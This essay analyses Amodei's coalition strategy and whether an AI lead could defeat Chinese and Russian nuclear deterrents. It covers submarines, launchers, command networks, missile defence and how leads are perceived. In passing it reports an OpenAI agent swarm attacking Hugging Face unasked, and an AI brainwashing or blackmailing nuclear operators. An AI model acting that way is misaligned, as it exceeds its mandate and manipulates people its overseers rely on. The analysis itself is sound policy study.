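Amodei restated the plan in June 2026, in the last part of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on American policy. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He again calls for a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to outsiders. The coalition would grow by making membership more attractive over time and staying out less so.

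In this more detailed version, members would coordinate safety rules and drug approvals, and would defend one another with jointly produced drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Amodei also writes that members would keep full authority over their own affairs, which sounds a little like Aschenbrenner's noninterference. But the coalition would extend this respect to states that had already accepted its standards, and China would have to change how it governs to qualify.

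Amodei writes that, ideally, "the entire world would eventually join" the coalition, which would be in a strong position to "contain and outcompete" any regimes that refused. Containment replaces the stick of his 2024 strategy and demands less than forcing an adversary to stop competing. The United States contained the Soviet Union for four decades without taking away its deterrent. But Amodei still wants an advantage like that of marines over swordsmen, which would allow a country to do much more than contain its rivals. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". That description is too mild in one respect, because neither superpower held such a large lead for long during the Cold War.

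### Slowing down while staying ahead

In January, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on, and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. Export controls could hold China back for a few years, and the democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

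By September he had changed his mind about the pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He proposes three steps:

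1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic commits itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

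The third step departs from the entente strategy. In the 2024 version, adversaries would come to terms after the democracies had gained their advantage. Amodei now wants to negotiate with them during the race, over a danger that both sides face. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself and compares it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He considers it barely possible and warns the democracies not to be naive.

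Amodei still wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he rejects any slowdown that would let China overtake them, and that he still wants chip restrictions and better protection against model theft. In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarises the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes a hotline that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents, and repeats that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

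The comparison with SALT shows why China may be reluctant to accept a speed limit combined with export controls. When the first SALT agreements were signed in 1972, each superpower could already retaliate after a first strike, and the accompanying treaty limited the missile defences that might have removed this ability. The agreements therefore protected a rough balance. The speed limit and export controls would instead slow both countries while one was ahead, and would help to keep it ahead. China might still accept, because AI that escaped human control would threaten Beijing too, but it would have to value protection from that danger more than the chance to catch up.

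Some early reactions suggest how the offer sounds to China. *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology, the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper's hostility is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept in private. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says the case for export controls may be sound, but he finds it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He would start from what both countries stand to lose.

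Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and then asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei did not answer that question in 2024, and his later essays do not answer it directly. A slower pace might help by giving both governments time to adjust and talk, but a government that expected to lose would also have more time to act on that expectation.

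### The comparison with 1914

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, objects to the word "entente". The Entente was one side of the alliance system that turned an assassination in Sarajevo into a world war. The article argues that when two armed blocs face each other, a small incident can draw in every member, and that AI weapons would make the result far worse. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack, so the other country arms itself too.

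The critique also questions his division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that repression at home does not make a country dangerous to its neighbours, and that the United States has a much worse record of attacking other countries than China. If that is right, a coalition that armed the United States to contain China would be arming the more aggressive country.

Amodei's essays suggest a reply. The alliances of 1914 were closed, and neither planned to admit the other, but his coalition would be open to any country that met its standards. The two blocs were also matched evenly enough that each could hope to win, whereas nobody would expect to win a war against a coalition with a three-year lead in powerful AI. Amodei argues mainly from what AI would make possible, rather than from the American record. A country without powerful AI would be as helpless against a country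 that had it as mice against humans, so a peaceful past would offer little protection. He ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and he wants firm limits on how democracies use it.

These answers are only partly convincing. An offer to join the coalition does little for a government that thinks the conditions of joining would end its rule. Most of the limits Amodei proposes for democracies protect their own citizens from surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. He suggests an international taboo on some offensive uses of such weapons, but nothing in his proposals would stop the coalition from threatening China's nuclear forces. The promise of mutual defence could also spread a local conflict, much as Current Affairs warns.

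The appeal to superiority is the weakest part of the reply. In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because Russia was rearming and building railways towards its western frontier, and they expected Germany's position to be much worse by about 1917. Historians disagree about how far this fear caused the war. To the extent that it did, the parallel is more troubling for Amodei than Current Affairs suggests, because his strategy depends on the adversary seeing that its position will keep getting worse. The incident hotline he welcomed could help stop an accident from becoming a war, but it would do much less to restrain a government that had concluded it should fight before it was too late.

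## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear arsenal

The coalition can dictate terms to China or Russia only if it could fight them and survive. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make this possible through better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and mass-produced interceptors. He adds that new science might let a country deactivate all of its rival's warheads remotely, but does not suggest how.

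"Situational Awareness" uses the Gulf War as its main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. The American-led coalition lost only 292 people while killing tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers. But if Iraq had had a few nuclear weapons that could reach Riyadh or Tel Aviv, the coalition would have had to consider whether Saddam Hussein would use them as his army collapsed. Better tanks would have done little to prevent that.

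The war also provides some direct evidence against Aschenbrenner's view, from the hunt for Iraq's missiles. Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers mounted on trucks. The coalition controlled the air and searched for the launchers throughout the war, but the survey the US Air Force commissioned afterwards could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. This shows that an army can be decades ahead and destroy thousands of tanks, yet still miss mobile launchers. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, however, because sensors have improved enormously since then.

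Assessing Aschenbrenner's claims requires guessing what a superintelligence could invent. Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, compares unlimited guessing to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, one can imagine a way around every defence, and discussing policy is pointless. He therefore looks for tasks that even a superintelligence would find hard. This is a sensible way to plan, but it cannot rule out the surprises Aschenbrenner expects. The analysts' arguments are strongest about weapons that extend existing engineering.

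### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find, for reasons Winter-Levy gives in the interview with 80,000 Hours. A submarine can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it arrives distorted. Submarines are also getting quieter, while shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines sometimes fail to notice each other until they collide, as a British and a French one did in 2009.

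AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are each too faint to use alone. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a wake that satellite radar can detect. Software could compare these traces with sonar recordings and intercepted messages, and underwater drones could follow up. But the attacker would need an enormous number of drones and sensors. Most underwater drones cannot run for long and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also confuse the sensors by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Edward Geist, a RAND analyst whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining so many readings may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy does not go that far, but he cites a study in which Tom Stefanick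 expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Some navies' submarines are easier to track than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. China may be in a similar position today. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines at sea at any time and that these submarines are two orders of magnitude noisier than American or Russian ones. It concludes that they would probably not survive a first strike.

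China can reduce the risk by keeping its submarines close to home, where its own sensors and ships can protect them, and it has fitted them with longer-range missiles. Fearon passes on a more extreme suggestion that, if AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, they could move to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow them.

### Mobile launchers

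Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching for them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China has also paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training the software.

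The attacker can bombard the whole area that a launcher could have reached since the last sighting, so it does not need an exact location. Faster tracking would shrink this area. In open country, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour, but only 1.4 square kilometres after one minute, which a single warhead could destroy. The area grows with the square of both the time and the speed, so doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker must cover.

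The owner can therefore make the attacker's task much harder without advanced AI of its own. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald on countermeasures such as netting over roads and decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, the owner could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. All of this assumes that the launchers have left their bases, but Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep them in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack would find them at known locations.

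### Command networks

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. The American network for nuclear command and communications contains more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Other nuclear powers also rely on duplicate systems. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so better targeting would not make them vulnerable.

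Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks. They could disable early-warning systems or interrupt orders, perhaps for just long enough for the attacker to destroy the launchers. But the attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, so it would have to build a model of a system whose details are among the rival's best-kept secrets.

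Fearon expects states to respond by isolating nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and checking orders against printed tables of random codes. He admits these precautions would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the systems, although he suspects that there would then be at least five worse problems than nuclear weapons.

Several states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister can order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the national command was gone. An attack on the leadership of such a state might therefore cause the launch it was meant to prevent.

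A coalition could try to get around its rival's nuclear arsenal by never giving the rival a clear reason to use it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, suggests that the coalition could weaken the rival in steps too small to justify nuclear war, or use AI to persuade its leaders not to retaliate. Amodei worries that autocracies might take over democracies in a similar way. The method would work only if the rival never settled on a point at which it would retaliate, and pressure short of war has not worked on North Korea.

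### Missile defence

A defence against a large nuclear attack would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. They might stop a single missile, but a Russian attack would overwhelm them. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

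Aschenbrenner supports his forecast of much better defences with Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. Israel could absorb the three or so conventional missiles that got through, but three nuclear warheads could have destroyed its largest cities. The United States would also be harder to defend than Israel, a small country with concentrated defences, because it would have to protect a continent against missiles from several directions.

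AI could predict the paths of missiles more accurately and help distinguish warheads from decoys, which are light balloons or other objects that look like warheads in space. But decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. A rival could also disguise its test flights so that American software learned the wrong patterns.

Pimpale thinks AI could change these economics. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands more on the ground, and argues that automated design and production could make them cheap enough for a superpower's normal defence budget. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and assumes AI systems that work like tireless engineers, not superintelligence. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready to disarm its rival within two to five years. He accepts that at some point better AI would stop speeding up the work, because engineers would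 still have to wait for experiments. Fearon puts more weight on such delays, since even a brilliant design has to be funded and manufactured, and soldiers trained to use it, before it becomes a working weapon.

Even a perfect defence against missiles would not protect cities from every nuclear weapon. A state could send bombs by underwater drone or hide them near an enemy's ports. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out drug smugglers should expect to keep out small nuclear devices. An AI might find them all, but the government relying on it would have to be almost certain it had found every one.

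### The odds of destroying every warhead

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Russia had about 4,400 in its military stockpile. The head of US Strategic Command put the Russian figure at about 4,600, including 2,600 for the strategic forces that could attack the United States.

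As an illustration, not an estimate of how a real attack would go, suppose an attacker has to destroy 600 warheads and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, six warheads survive. The probability that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.24 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one, or an average of one miss in about 5,700.

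| Number of warheads | Chance of destroying each one | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 99% | 0.34 | 71% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.24% |
| 600 | 99.98% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4,400 | 99% | 44 | Practically zero |

The first row matters because China does not keep most of its warheads ready to fire. Kristensen and Korda think it may have up to 34 deployed with its forces, while nearly all the others are stored away from their missiles. A surprise attacker would still have to destroy the stored warheads, since China could use any survivors later, but China could launch few of them during the attack.

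Real warheads also survive or are destroyed in groups. If the 600 warheads are on six submarines, with 100 on each, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads is still six, but the chance that none survives rises to 94 percent. In most of the remaining cases, one submarine escapes with its 100 warheads. Concentrating the warheads therefore makes the attacker more likely to destroy them all, but makes failure far worse.

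A shared command system has a similar effect. If every launch order passes through one network, a single cyberattack might stop all 600 warheads, but if it fails, the rival can fire every warhead that survives the strike. A single mistake by the attacker may also affect the whole strike. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has invented a decoy that fools the attacker's sensors, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 percent, however well everything else works. This is why Fearon stresses that a realistic test is impossible. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and he cannot see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation that nobody has ever tried.

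Missile defence can greatly improve the chance of escaping unharmed. In the example with 600 independent warheads, stopping 90 percent of the surviving warheads would raise that chance from 0.24 percent to about 55 percent, and stopping 99 percent would raise it to about 94 percent. For this reason, Pimpale considers missile defence to be what makes the scheme viable.

Governments may also disagree about how many surviving weapons are too many. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academic theorists see little value in destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Kroenig and Rosenstein take the second view in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*. They want the United States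 to keep aiming at its adversaries' nuclear forces, partly because this might reduce the damage in a war.

According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy in November 2025, they think even a 95 percent effective strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. She doubted this during the interview, since a leader might see an attack by five weapons very differently from an attack by 300. Whether that difference matters probably depends on what the leader wants. A government that already expects a nuclear war might accept the loss of a few cities to save many more, but it is hard to imagine an American president accepting that loss to win a better settlement on AI.

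### An attack without warning

Pimpale's most favourable case for the attacker is a surprise strike in peacetime, when bombers are at their airfields, mobile launchers are in garrisons, and most submarines are in port. The attacker has to find only a handful of submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the target can respond. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could arrive in less than ten minutes, while he estimates that the target's leaders would need at least fifteen to understand the attack and order a response. He also thinks more accurate weapons with small warheads could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make the strike more acceptable to the attacker's leaders.

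The idea of using better technology to defeat a nuclear arsenal is older than modern AI. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study, which found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Around the same time, the United States could track nearly all Soviet missile submarines. American leaders did not attempt an attack, but the episode suggests that an ordinary arsenal can sometimes be fairly close to vulnerable.

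CSIS suggests that China's arsenal may already be vulnerable. It argues that accurate American weapons could destroy China's new silos, and that the silos will add little to its second-strike capability unless China can detect an attack and launch before the missiles arrive. China has only three early-warning satellites. If this assessment is right, AI might only have to improve American targeting and defences that are already quite good to threaten China's deterrent. Russia's force would be considerably harder to destroy because it is much larger and has quieter submarines and longer experience of early warning.

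But a surprise attack does not fit the strategies of Aschenbrenner or Amodei, who want the rival to see that it cannot win and accept the offer. A capability the rival doesn't know about cannot persuade it, and is useful only if the coalition starts a nuclear war. Pimpale also considers a public version, in which the leading country displays its weapons so that the rival gives up without a fight. He concedes that this would give the rival time to prepare countermeasures, but he expects the leader's better AI to overcome them faster than the rival can build them.

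Lalwani doubts that an American president would trust an AI that claimed to know the location of every Chinese warhead, or risk hundreds of nuclear launches on that claim. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them against the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected the public to object. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more optimistic about the technology. It argues that a large lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

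### How nuclear states protect their arsenals

A country that fears for its deterrent can protect it in several ways, most of which do not require catching up in AI.

| Measure | How it helps | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | The attacker has more targets to destroy | Rivals may build more of their own |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave their silos before the attack arrives | A false alarm could start a war |
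| Delegated launch authority | Officers can retaliate after losing contact with the capital | More people could start a war by mistake |
| Automatic retaliation | The country can respond after its leaders are dead | A technical fault could cause a launch |
| New delivery systems | Weapons can avoid existing defences | Rivals may have less time to identify an attack |

Russia's reaction to American missile defence shows how seriously a nuclear state can take a threat that does not yet exist. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences since 1972. The system it then built could not have stopped a large Russian attack. But Fearon thinks the withdrawal and Russian worries about future defences helped motivate Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear weapon over long distances and might wait on the seabed.

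Kristensen and Korda report that Russia launched a submarine to carry Poseidon in November 2025. A month earlier, it had tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. Russia also claims to have equipped two missile regiments with Avangard, a glider that can change course at more than five times the speed of sound. Any of these weapons could avoid defences designed for the predictable path of a ballistic missile.

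Such a response can also take a long time. Burevestnik suffered several catastrophic failures and is probably still years from deployment. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Russia had two decades to respond to a weak American defence, but a country facing rapid progress in AI might have much less time.

China has moved faster. Researchers found its three large new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, and by the end of 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. China is completing another 30 silos in mountainous areas in the east, according to Defence Industry Europe's report on SIPRI's findings. It now has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although it has far fewer warheads. China is also developing an early-warning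 system, and Kristensen and Korda think it is developing a posture more like the American and Russian ones, with some missiles ready to launch at short notice. This would address the weakness CSIS identifies in the silos.

Analysts disagree about China's motives. Kroenig and Rosenstein think that Beijing wants a larger arsenal to coerce the United States and displace it as the leading power. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, puts more emphasis on retaliation. It says that Russia and China have adapted their forces so that they can still strike back despite better American precision weapons and missile defences, and that leaders in both countries think the nuclear balance is moving in their favour. The two motives are compatible, but the desire to preserve retaliation matters more for the first premise. If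 both governments are already protecting their deterrents from American technology, they will probably continue to do so as the United States adds superintelligence to that technology.

Arms control no longer limits this competition much. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and given each data about the other's forces. Before it expired, Kroenig and Rosenstein urged Washington to load more warheads onto existing missiles as soon as the treaty ended, because the United States would soon have to deter two large nuclear powers at once. They thought the era of treaties with numerical limits was probably over, but still supported measures such as advance notice of missile launches.

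The Trump administration's plan for a missile shield, the Golden Dome, gives Russia and China another reason to expand their nuclear arsenals. Earlier American policy relied on deterrence, not missile defence, to protect the country from Russia and China. The order that began the Golden Dome covers attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones and calls for interceptors in space. Russia and China can see that the United States wants a shield like the one Aschenbrenner imagines, even though it does not yet have one.

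### Why Russia matters

Pimpale treats Russia only as a possible target of a disarming strike, because it has no significant AI industry and cannot make its own advanced chips. He expects the Russian military to rely on open models that are several years behind the best ones. But a government does not need the best AI to build decoys, move launchers, hide torpedoes or give a submarine commander permission to retaliate. Russia also has the largest arsenal, so the United States would need to be far more successful against Russia than against China.

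The United States would also struggle to build a force that threatened only China. Satellites that could follow trucks in western China could follow them in Siberia, and interceptors in orbit would pass over both countries. Russia would therefore have reason to fear an American lead even if Washington saw China as its only serious competitor. If the United States disarmed China alone, Russia would still have thousands of warheads and might conclude that it was next. To remove that danger, the United States would have to disarm both countries at the same time or persuade Russia that it was safe, which would be difficult just after showing that nuclear weapons no longer protected the countries that had them.

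Aschenbrenner's plan treats success against China as the main test, but Russia's nuclear arsenal would probably be harder to defeat with an AI lead. A lead that could defeat 620 Chinese warheads, many of them in storage, might still leave Russia able to destroy dozens of American cities.

### Stronger deterrence and more dangerous accidents

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If the advantage comes slowly, countermeasures should preserve deterrence, because hiding and dispersing weapons is usually easier than finding all of them. If it comes within a year or two, an arsenal could be vulnerable at times. Some improvements would be hard for the rival to notice, such as software that found more in the satellite images the United States already had, while others, such as a hundred thousand interceptors,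 would be much harder to hide.

Even after a very fast advance in AI, the leading country's military would still have to build weapons, train people to use them and change its plans, and its political leaders would have to decide to take the risk of attacking. These delays would give the rival some time, but the safest countermeasures are often slow too. Quieter submarines, for example, take many years to design and build. A government with only months could put up netting and decoys, but it might also take steps that make its arsenal harder to destroy and an accident more likely, such as sending its launchers onto the roads, putting more missiles on alert, or allowing officers to fire without orders from the capital.

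Launch on warning is especially dangerous because leaders have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. A less patient officer might have reported an attack, and an automatic system would have had no one to question the warning. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are already on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. They also warn that missiles with several warheads increase the pressure to fire early, since one such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos.

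AI could add to this pressure by making attacks faster and more accurate, or relieve some of it by helping to identify false alarms. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear states now use AI mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not for launch decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* supports keeping humans in control of those decisions but warns that states have not agreed on what human control means and have no way to enforce it. A state that expected its leaders to die in the first few minutes of a war would have a strong reason to interpret human control loosely.

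Fear that the United States might gain the ability to disarm them could lead Russia and China to put their nuclear weapons on higher alert. This would be a serious problem for the strategies of Aschenbrenner and Amodei even if the United States never gained that ability. Russia and China could become better able to retaliate and harder to coerce, and the United States could face a greater risk of nuclear war by mistake.

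## Whether both sides would recognise a decisive lead

The second premise is that the rival would know it had lost. Its leaders would have to judge which side had the better AI, how quickly the United States could turn its AI into weapons, and whether those weapons would work against their forces. They could be sure that American models were better and still not know whether the United States could find their submarines. Mueller argues in his chapter in Kreps et al. that leaders' beliefs about these matters affect the risk of war more than the facts do.

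### Which side has the better AI

Satellites cannot measure progress in AI the way they count missile silos. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter that the important advances are in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can hardly assess. Large datacentres are visible, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, explains in another chapter that they reveal little because a country can run datacentres abroad, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and better algorithms get more out of them.

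Outsiders can at least test the models that companies release. Many comparisons are between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two types is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at cyber tasks in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as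 closed models released four to seven months before them. The table includes several other estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Date of estimate | What the tests covered | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, judged from photographs | About 7 months |
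| October 2026 | Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The general gap grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. A Chinese official could use these figures to argue either that China was catching up or that it was falling behind.

The figures are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's index, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, but the margins of error overlap. The closed Chinese models that Epoch AI tested did no better than Kimi. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, but developers do have an incentive to tune their models to well-known tests. The newsletter Interconnects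 points out that the choice of tests greatly affects the result, and that Epoch AI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, both run the models in simple setups, without the software that developers train them to use.

Even if the true gap is twice the four or seven months that public tests suggest, it is only eight or fourteen months, well short of the two years in Aschenbrenner's plan. He expected that lead only after the United States had locked down its laboratories, so the present gap doesn't show that a two-year lead is impossible. But Beijing has watched Chinese companies match American models within months, year after year, and would need good evidence to believe that they could no longer do so.

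Locking down the laboratories would make that evidence harder to get. Brundage notes that companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Commercial competition thus keeps the public models fairly close to the best ones. If a secret government project stopped releasing its models, China could test only old ones, and it might think the gap was still a few months when it had grown to two years.

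Test scores also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries could have equally good models while one had ten times the computing power to run them. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain, and how long each would take to redirect its computers in an emergency.

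### How quickly better AI becomes weapons

Military research used to require many scientists and a lot of money, which foreign intelligence services could notice. Pruet and colleagues think AI could change this, because an adversary might be unable to detect a discovery made inside a small datacentre. In their example, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. The country using it would have made a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment.

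Nobody knows how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues cite two researchers who warn that AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful, but also Microsoft's chief executive, who aims to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. None of the senior national security figures they interviewed was confident of predicting what would happen. If well-connected Americans cannot agree on what American AI will do, Chinese analysts, who have less information, are unlikely to predict it better.

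A rival could watch for the factories that new weapons would need, but it might doubt that the United States would use its AI well. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to use it better or doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. They would then know they were behind in research but not think they had lost.

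Chinese leaders may not see AI as a contest that one side can win outright. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and that the country's most comprehensive AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. A country can adopt electricity a few years late without losing its independence. Leaders who think of AI this way could treat a two-year American lead as an economic problem. They might change their minds quickly if their own scientists warned them about superintelligence, so the official plans are only a weak guide to how they would react later.

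### Whether the weapons would work

Fearon argues that nobody can realistically test a disarming strike, so neither side could be sure how one would turn out. He adds that cyberattacks make all complex military operations harder to trust, because a commander whose system fails may not know whether the enemy caused the failure.

American secrecy adds to the uncertainty. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how the United States restricts knowledge of its most sensitive weapons to small groups. Even in classified war games, players may hear only that a secret capability exists and that they should assume it works. One American participant called this "magic pixie dust". Very few officials know about all of their country's secret capabilities, and those who do are usually too busy to work out how they fit together. The second premise therefore requires a foreign government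 to understand American strength better than most American officials do.

### Why the leader would both reveal and hide its strength

The coalition would want China to know the coalition's strength, but many of the capabilities that might defeat a nuclear arsenal work only while the rival doesn't know about them. Green and Long give the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept the tracking secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them.

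A government in this position has three options, and each has a serious disadvantage:

- It can say nothing and keep the capability, but this does nothing to make the offer more persuasive.
- It can claim to have the capability without showing how it works, but the rival will probably suspect a bluff. A coalition that was not strong enough would have the same reason to make the claim.
- It can prove the claim with a demonstration, but this may tell the rival how to counter the weapon.

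Proof of its strength might also provoke an attack, so the coalition might prefer to hide its progress until its defences were ready and then reveal it suddenly.

Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated, or if the adversary may be unable to counter it. By this reasoning, the coalition would reveal its interceptors and robot factories but conceal a way into China's nuclear command network, since China could close that way in if it knew about it. The best evidence of a decisive lead would then arrive late, because the coalition would have to build the interceptors and factories first.

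A sudden revelation might not be a sign of strength. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a state in a crisis may reveal secret weapons as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A rival that knew about the last of these motives could take an American announcement as a sign that the United States was worried.

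### Two ways to misjudge the lead

The rival could underestimate a decisive lead or imagine one that didn't exist.

| | The rival thinks it has lost | The rival thinks its arsenal will still protect it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is decisive, or soon will be | It may accept the offer, or attack while it still can | It refuses an offer that it might have accepted with better information |
| The lead is not decisive | It may give in needlessly, or attack to prevent a danger that does not exist | It refuses, and deterrence continues |

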